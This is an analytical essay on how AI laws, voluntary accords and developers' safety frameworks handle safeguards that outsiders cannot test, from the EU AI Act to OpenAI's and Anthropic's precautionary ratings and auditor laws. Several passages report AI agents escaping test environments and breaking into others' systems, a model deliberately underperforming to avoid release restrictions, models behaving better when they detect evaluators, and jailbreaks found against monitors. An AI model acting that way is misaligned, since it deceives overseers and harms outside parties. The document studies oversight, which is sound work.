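Outsiders can test modest claims about an AI developer's safeguards but not the strongest ones. Legislators have written rules without waiting for better tests. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois later passed their own laws. In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

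Four questions help compare these rules with the older ones for reactors and infusion pumps: what brings a developer under the rule, what every covered developer must do, whether a good safeguard reduces those requirements, and who checks compliance.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk, specific to the most capable models, of serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so the Act uses training computation as a proxy. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

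A common estimate of this figure multiplies the number of values that training sets (the parameters) by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, that gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

which is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments the same model would exceed it. An inspector can check this from the developer's records, which makes it a convenient trigger. But the number reflects how capable a model is likely to be, and a careful developer crosses the threshold at the same point as a careless one.

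According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers above the threshold must also test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers from theft. Developers of free, open-source models above the threshold have the same duties.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urge the Commission to update it. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but the text as amended in July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵.

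### Why safeguards don't rebut the presumption

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online text, lets the developer argue in the same notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. They end when the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the argument, and continue if it rejects the argument. Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against the developer, as it usually does against a vendor under a conservative default.

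A developer can use benchmark results to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This should become easier as the best models improve, because a model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations will fall further behind them. However, a developer making this argument wants low scores and could get them by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can't rebut the presumption by showing that it has mitigated a systemic risk, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The firm adds that a developer may struggle to show that worrying abilities have not emerged and will not. Like the claim that a program contains no hidden function, this is a claim of absence, and it is probably untestable for a large model.

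The AI Act does not count safeguards at the classification stage, which makes it stricter than the current medical software standard. One justification, as with medical software, is that classification can come before there is a finished product to test. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, when it has not yet built most of its filters and monitors.

That reason weakens once the model is on the market and its safeguards have a record. Another reason for keeping the rule is that someone who steals or retrains a model may be able to remove its safeguards. But this applies more to some safeguards than others, and the rule gives developers of well-contained and poorly contained models the same classification.

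### What the Code of Practice fixes

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out the extra duties. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides it in a chapter on safety and security. Developers may sign the Code or show the Commission that they comply with the Act by other adequate means. Most of the relevant developers have signed, but Meta refused.

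Every signatory must write a framework that sets out how it will manage risk, and must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model by the time it is released. (The AI Office may allow a short delay for the full report.) Four risks need assessment whatever the model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
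- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

The Code is most specific about theft. A developer's security must aim to stop, at a minimum, insider threats and attacks by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The measures listed for meeting that goal include keeping a register of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypting the weights with at least 256-bit security, and reviewing who has access at least every six months. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but must justify the change.

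A model is exempt from the security requirements if it is less capable than a model that anybody can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

### What the Code leaves to developers

Signatories may release a model only if its systemic risks are "acceptable", but each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The developer must divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers based mainly on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also explain why its criteria are adequate.

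The developer must also add a safety margin that allows for tests that underestimate the model, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number.

Suppose two developers have identical filters, which experts take 40 hours to defeat. Both decide that 20 hours would be acceptable if they could trust the test completely. One doubles that figure as a safety margin, so its filter meets the 40-hour requirement and it can release its model. The other triples it to 60 hours and must improve its filter first. Both could be following the Code. The toxicologists' factor of 100 had hardly more scientific basis, but it applied to every food additive and producers couldn't choose their own.

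The Code treats monitoring similarly. Its examples of things to report to the AI Office include a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. A developer in OpenAI's position with GPT-6 Astra would therefore have to disclose the decline in monitorability if it affected how well the safeguards worked. But the Code sets no level below which monitoring is too weak to rely on.

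The Code's rules on testing lie in between. Both the developer's staff and independent outside evaluators must normally test the model. The evaluators should have adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. By that standard, Apollo Research's three days with Astra were very short, though OpenAI also used other evaluators.

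The developer chooses the evaluators. If it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This principle is cautious, but the developer also decides how much weight to give that uncertainty.

Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, writes that signing creates a presumption of compliance, but Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Following a harmonised standard would give a developer stronger protection through a presumption of conformity.

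### Lighter treatment for models no more capable than an older one

The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If this holds for every risk the developer has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

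To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any change in its behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

Suppose last year's model scored 60 on a test of dangerous biology and passed the full assessment. A new model that scores 55 with the same filters would probably qualify for this relief, but one that scores 75 would not, even if its filters took experts ten times as long to defeat. Stronger safeguards therefore can't qualify a model for the relief, though weaker ones can disqualify it.

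The rule may exist because capability scores are easier to compare than safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute has shown that testers can measure how long experts need to defeat a filter. The Code could give some credit, at least for misuse, when tests show that a filter takes experts a long time to defeat.

The relief also favours established developers. A developer must know the reference model well enough to assess it fully. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, but for someone else's model the developer would need all the relevant information, including the weights, which a competitor is unlikely to share. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

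### Enforcement since August 2026

The extra duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

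According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and can use formal powers if those are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

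The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates these questions to early November, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* mentions requests in October. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies, though possibly not until January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The AI Act has exemptions for research, but the sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

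Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as required but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a reporting duty can't produce evidence of them.

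The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is between two and three people for each of the 15 developers to be supervised. The Code's lead drafters had called for 100 staff, and a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 by 2030.

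### Late standards and postponed duties

The AI Act has a separate set of duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a medical device. For these duties, the EU planned to use harmonised standards, as it usually does. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first public consultation on a draft standard, for quality management, opened in October 2025, less than a year before most of the duties were to begin.

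In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that, according to Lawfare, depended on whether the standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were ready. The final amendment took effect in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, 2 August 2028. Wilson Sonsini notes that the delay did not affect enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models.

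The EU let high-risk systems stay on the market without meeting the new requirements until the standards were ready. Requiring companies to prove compliance without standards would have been costly. The AI Act also allows the Commission to write common specifications instead, but the legislators preferred a delay. The railway committee also lacked accepted methods, but it kept its advice against machine learning.

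The 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models. Their developers may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard for them exists.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the most requirements. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

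In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies powers to verify what they say. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this suits a technology that changes quickly, because regulating too early could entrench a bad policy and waiting could expose people to serious risks.

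Under SB 53, the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. A promise to stop releasing models above a certain level of risk therefore becomes a duty that the attorney general can enforce, while a promise to "consider appropriate measures" leaves very little to enforce. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A penalty for false statements deters the most confident companies least, as in Corts's model of advertising claims.

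New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. The act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban and follows California's approach more closely. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

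Illinois's SB 315 uses a similar framework and adds outside audits from 2028. This could be a substantial improvement, because an auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether its staff acted on the results. But an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own framework can pass a company that promised little in it.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignores it may be embarrassed, but the accord sets no fines and gives no one the power to stop a release.

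The accord covers how companies supervise themselves and sets no common safety level for their models. Its signatories also differ greatly; Nvidia, for example, is best known for making chips.

| Regime | What triggers the duty | What is the same for every developer | Whether a good safeguard earns relief | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ training operations, unless the developer rebuts the presumption, or a Commission decision | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security; for signatories, four common risks and a list of security measures | Not from the classification, but it helps to show that a model's risk is acceptable | The developer, outside evaluators it chooses, and the AI Office |
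| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, reports on new models and incident reports | No | The developer, with state bodies receiving reports and the attorney general able to sue |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No | The developer and a state oversight office |
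| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, with audits from 2028 | As in California | Outside auditors as well as the state |
| White House accord | Signing it | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | There is no legal duty to relax | The company and its auditor |

### Whether the rules set a common level of safety

The table suggests that the rules are uniform in their triggers and paperwork but let each developer decide what level of safety is enough. Martino Lena supports this reading, arguing that the Code specifies where developers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant, so a developer that discloses little may still comply. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers must make these judgements, so that outsiders can compare their choices.

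AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) takes a different view and credits the Code with turning the Act's general duties into concrete standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The section on theft best supports this view. Every signatory must defend against at least the attacker with a €1 million budget, and the accompanying list resembles a design requirement because an inspector can check for the encryption and the access register.

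That part of the Code fits the pattern in older industries, where rule-setters prescribe what an inspector can see. The Code has common measures for security because engineers broadly agree on what good security involves. It has no comparable list for training a model to respect limits, where neither developers nor regulators know which measures are enough. It lists safety measures such as filters and staged access only as examples.

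The EU's rules also do more than require paperwork. Signatories promise not to release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, and the Commission can require measures from a developer whose judgement it rejects. If it did this often, its decisions could together set a common level of safety. As of early December 2026, though, the only formal steps it was publicly known to have taken against frontier model developers were requests for information.

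Some AI rules set the same substantive limit for everyone, contrary to the idea that AI laws leave substance to developers. On 2 December 2026 an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban isn't an example of pooling, because the EU objects to the product itself and would presumably keep the ban even if it knew exactly how safe every developer was.

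The reading is therefore mostly right about the safety of frontier models, with security as the main exception. When evidence is missing, these rules are more lenient than many older defaults. A British reactor operator with no good evidence about a computer gets hardly any credit for it and must protect the plant another way, whereas an AI developer with little evidence about a safeguard must either widen its safety margin by an amount it chooses or explain its approach in a public document.

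Not every older industry was stricter. Banks once used operational risk models that worked in much the same way as the Code, but every bank had to estimate the loss it would exceed in only one year in 1,000. AI developers' estimates have no common target, so the AI Office will find it harder to say that two developers with similar models have accepted different levels of risk.

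## When developers apply cautious defaults to themselves

AI laws mostly let each developer decide how much safety is enough, and some developers have adopted conservative defaults for part of that decision. If these developers can't show that a new model lacks a dangerous ability, they treat the model as having it and add the safeguards it would require. In announcing the decision, they usually say that they "cannot rule out" the ability.

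These defaults appear in company policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and list the safeguards each threshold requires. Two voluntary examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required them when Anthropic had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below that level of capability.

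Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the need for them, though it hadn't established that the model needed them. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for Anthropic to rule out that need. Opus 4 did clearly better on some test tasks related to weapons, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

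Anthropic added classifiers to guard against misuse, at first only for biological weapons, and paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. It also added more than 100 security controls to guard against theft of the model's weights. For example, a second person must approve any request for access to the weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which are so large that a slow connection would give staff time to notice a theft.

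Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, but under the lighter ASL-2 protections, because Sonnet 4's results on the weapons tests did not approach the level of concern. The tests could distinguish the two models, even though they did not establish what Opus 4, the stronger model, could do.

### ChatGPT agent and its successors

Two months later OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, a "High" rating for biology and chemistry. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) argues that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together take a model past it. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one might never notice that this had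 happened.

The rating required safeguards before release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model then determined whether the answer was safe to show the user. OpenAI also banned users who tried to build biological weapons. Fortune (2025) quotes one of its researchers, who thought that a release without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

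OpenAI gave later models the same rating. It applied the rating to GPT-5's reasoning model, repeating that it had no definitive evidence, and then to GPT-5-Codex. By February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. A developer that has already built the filters can keep using them with relatively little effort, but to remove them it would have to show that a newer model is less dangerous than an older one.

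### GPT-5.3-Codex

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the search for serious flaws and ways to exploit them. In late 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not meet this threshold, but expected a model to cross it soon.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests: finding and exploiting flaws, doing so consistently, and completing an attack on a simulated network. OpenAI set a "canary threshold" for each. A model that merits a High rating should pass all three, so failing any of them rules the rating out. Passing all three doesn't confirm the rating, because the model could still fail against a real network, where defenders would fight back.

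Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is High. A truly High model would pass all three tests 98 per cent of the time, and a weaker one 30 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is High becomes

(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 45 per cent

If it fails, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.7 per cent

A failed test is nearly conclusive, but a passed test leaves the odds close to even, so the developer needs a default to decide what to do.

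GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It completed 80 per cent of the simulated network scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks, but OpenAI still treated it as High. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the model, he said without qualification that it "hits 'high'", according to Fortune.

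The rating required OpenAI to monitor how people used the model, check the identity of those who often used its riskier functions, and train it to refuse harmful requests. The company did not assume the worst about every ability, though. It ruled out a High rating for AI self-improvement because the model did about as well as its predecessors, or slightly worse, on tests of research work.

### GPT-6 Astra

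On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so the uncertainty immediately affected the company's internal work.

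Besides pausing non-compliant work on Astra, OpenAI began using software tools to monitor every use of the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring requires about 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it covers. The most serious alerts also have a conservative default: staff must pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

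By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra was Critical. For example, during a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI had already strengthened its controls 25 days earlier because of the precautionary rating. This is the strongest argument for the rule, because a developer that waited for a firm finding would have run a Critical model with weaker controls during those 25 days.

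OpenAI also extended the stricter controls to other models. It applied the new isolation rules to all its cyber-related work and required monitoring whenever it trained or evaluated a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. In November it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

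| Model | Ability in doubt | Main requirements | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Helping people with basic training to make weapons of mass destruction | Classifiers, rewards for finding jailbreaks, controls against theft of the weights | Sonnet 4, released alongside it, stayed at ASL-2 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Helping a novice to cause severe biological harm | Refusals, two-stage monitoring, bans | GPT-5 and later models inherited the rating |
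| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Automating large-scale cyberattacks | Refusals, monitoring, identity checks for some users | OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol High |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Attacking well-protected systems without human help | Isolation and monitoring during development, then limits on release | Some controls spread to all cyber-related work |

### Doubt about the ability and doubt about the safeguard

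British nuclear inspectors know that a reactor can melt down. ONR's claim limit addresses their doubt about whether a computer will shut it down in time. The "cannot rule out" standard addresses doubt about whether a model is dangerous. It establishes that the model needs safeguards, but somebody must still decide whether those safeguards work, and developers have been less cautious about that decision.

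For GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, about one every 230 hours. The UK AI Security Institute then found one in about 10 hours. In a test designed to be difficult, the monitor caught 78 per cent of the risky prompts and 89 per cent of the risky answers. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitor still needed strengthening, but judged that its safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to find, and that anyone who found one would still face account checks and quick repairs. That is a reasonable argument for using several layers, but OpenAI published no failure rate for the layers combined and did not assume a high one in its absence.

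Generous credit for a safeguard can easily outweigh caution about an ability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that its model could help with an attack, and the evidence suggests that its safeguards would stop 90 per cent of attempts. Its best estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds is

0.45 × 0.10 = 4.5 per cent

Treating the model as dangerous raises the estimate to 10 per cent. If the developer then assumes the safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts, it falls to 1 per cent, less than a quarter of the original estimate.

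Caution about safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. On the difficult test, only 24 per cent of the answers that OpenAI's monitor flagged were risky. The rest were false alarms, and in real use some of those would interrupt people defending their own computers.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic's policy required the company to show that its safeguards made the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability, not just to list them. Testers had to demonstrate that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get useful help consistently. But a footnote left open how long testers should try and what counted as a pass, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the standard. Its security standard was more modest. It did not require Anthropic to claim that its defences would stop attackers working for a state that specifically targets the company.

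The two kinds of doubt overlap when a developer relies on a model's weakness to keep people safe. If it releases a model without special filters because the model can't help build a weapon, that inability serves as a safeguard. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the developer can't count the inability as protection unless tests support it, much as a maker of medical software can't count a program's reliability when choosing its class.

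It is hard to confirm that a model lacks a capability, because better prompting might reveal abilities that the tests missed. OpenAI therefore describes its test results as lower bounds, and counts refusals as correct answers so that caution doesn't lower a model's measured ability. Models may also deliberately underperform. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did so on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases its reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release.

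OpenAI did not apply the "cannot rule out" rule to every doubt. Its framework seemed to require safeguards even for internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. But it had no robust test for that ability and relied on indirect ones. A strict version of the rule would have presumed that the model could work autonomously, but OpenAI said it had no evidence of this yet.

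### Common thresholds and different commitments

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, compares the published policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of the policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, call for protecting the weights of models that cross them and adding safeguards against misuse, and describe conditions for stopping a release or further development.

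The policies differ in what triggers those measures. Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" and places alert thresholds below them, so that the company can prepare before a model reaches them. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the strictest response, stopping development, applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. That condition is harder to meet, because it excludes models that add little to what attackers can already do. Two developers with identical models, equally unsure about them, could therefore face different requirements.

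None of the four policies sets a common failure rate that safeguards must meet. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. The decisions about GPT-5.3-Codex support this criticism, since OpenAI could find its safeguards sufficient without meeting any published numerical threshold.

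### Defaults that the developer can withdraw

In 2025, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as the news publications Semafor and Transformer reported. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

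OpenAI had loosened its framework the year before. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, a decision that *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises as poorly argued. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports.

The argument for such clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one without making the public any safer. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful competitor can weaken everyone's requirements, and the default becomes least dependable when competition is strongest. A reactor operator can't lower ONR's expectations by pointing to a rival. By contrast, a law that requires a developer to follow its own framework doesn't stop the developer from writing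 a weaker one.

### Why the developers' defaults resemble each other

Pooling requires a rule-setter that can't tell vendors apart, but Anthropic and OpenAI each judged their own models, so this similarity isn't pooling. The term fits better within a single company. OpenAI, for example, keeps a series of models under the same biology safeguards because it can't tell which of them have crossed the threshold. But Anthropic treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently, which shows that a developer will separate its models when the evidence allows.

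Imitation explains more of the developers' caution. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and its first precautionary rating followed Anthropic's by two months. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, then presented OpenAI's decision to rate ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence as a model for other developers. The order of events doesn't prove copying, because the two companies' models were improving at about the same time and similar test results could have led both to the same decision.

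Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and both companies consulted SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, about how attackers might use their models. Two developers who hear about the same danger from the same experts are likely to set similar thresholds.

Some of the similarity is deliberate. Anthropic discussed biological threats with other experts at a meeting of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and OpenAI works through the same forum on cyber threats. OpenAI and other companies are also developing a common scale for rating jailbreaks. In September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The clauses about competitors also fit this explanation, because they make one company's caution depend on what the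 others do.

Most of the legal pressure came later. Anthropic activated ASL-3 before the EU had finished its Code of Practice and before California had passed its law, although both it and OpenAI knew that rules were coming. By May 2026 the influence of these rules was explicit. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU Code, but kept basing its decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

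Imitation and shared expertise are therefore the most likely explanations for the first precautionary ratings. The law probably accounts for a growing share of what developers now write down. Pooling between companies explains little so far.

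## Whether untestable AI safeguards will lead to strict common requirements

Neither the European Union nor any American state has yet set a strict level of safety that every frontier developer must meet. That may be only a matter of time. The history of older industries suggests an argument, with four premises, that such a requirement is coming:

1. Outsiders can't confirm the safeguards that matter most.
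2. Developers can't supply separating evidence by other means. Separating evidence is evidence that a safe developer can produce and an unsafe one can't, or only at much greater cost.
3. A body that can't tell developers apart must treat them alike.
4. It will set the common requirement cautiously.

If all four premises are true, the most careful developer and the most careless one will face the same demanding rule. The first premise is true of alignment and of promises to pause, but not of modest claims about filters, containment and security, which assessors can test if they have enough access. The other three are less certain.

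### What an evaluator inside the company could learn

An outside evaluator working in a developer's office could examine what the training rewarded, check whether staff acted on the monitor's alerts, and ask what happened the last time a test went badly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies host such evaluators. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require embedded evaluators.

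The best argument for embedding evaluators in companies is that good conduct is hard to fake for long. A careless company can prepare for a three-day visit, but to fool evaluators who stay for a year, it would have to answer alerts, record changes and follow its own rules nearly every day, which is most of what a careful company does.

Unlike Akerlof's car owner, an AI developer may not know whether its own model is aligned. Suppose two developers follow the same careful procedures, and one of their models ends up with a dangerous tendency that no test has triggered. Giving evaluators complete access would keep the developers from hiding what they know, but the evaluators would still write the same favourable report about both, because nobody has found the tendency.

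Models may also behave slightly better for evaluators than for the public. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones don't, so this form of evaluation awareness is now harder to spot.

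Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's work when the model has no indication that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, since samples of real use can show how often a model deletes files without asking, but a rare disaster would appear in them only after it had happened.

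Elon Musk has suggested that the leading AI companies test one another's models before release. A rival has the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. But it also has reasons to learn what it can about a competitor's product and to exaggerate any faults it finds, so a neutral party would have to check its findings.

### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors the state has designated as experts in assessing AI risks. By January 2028 a state agency must write criteria for designating these auditors and procedures for withdrawing the designation. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they would use, and the agency must consider whether they are independent of the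 companies they assess.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell the kinds of audit the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

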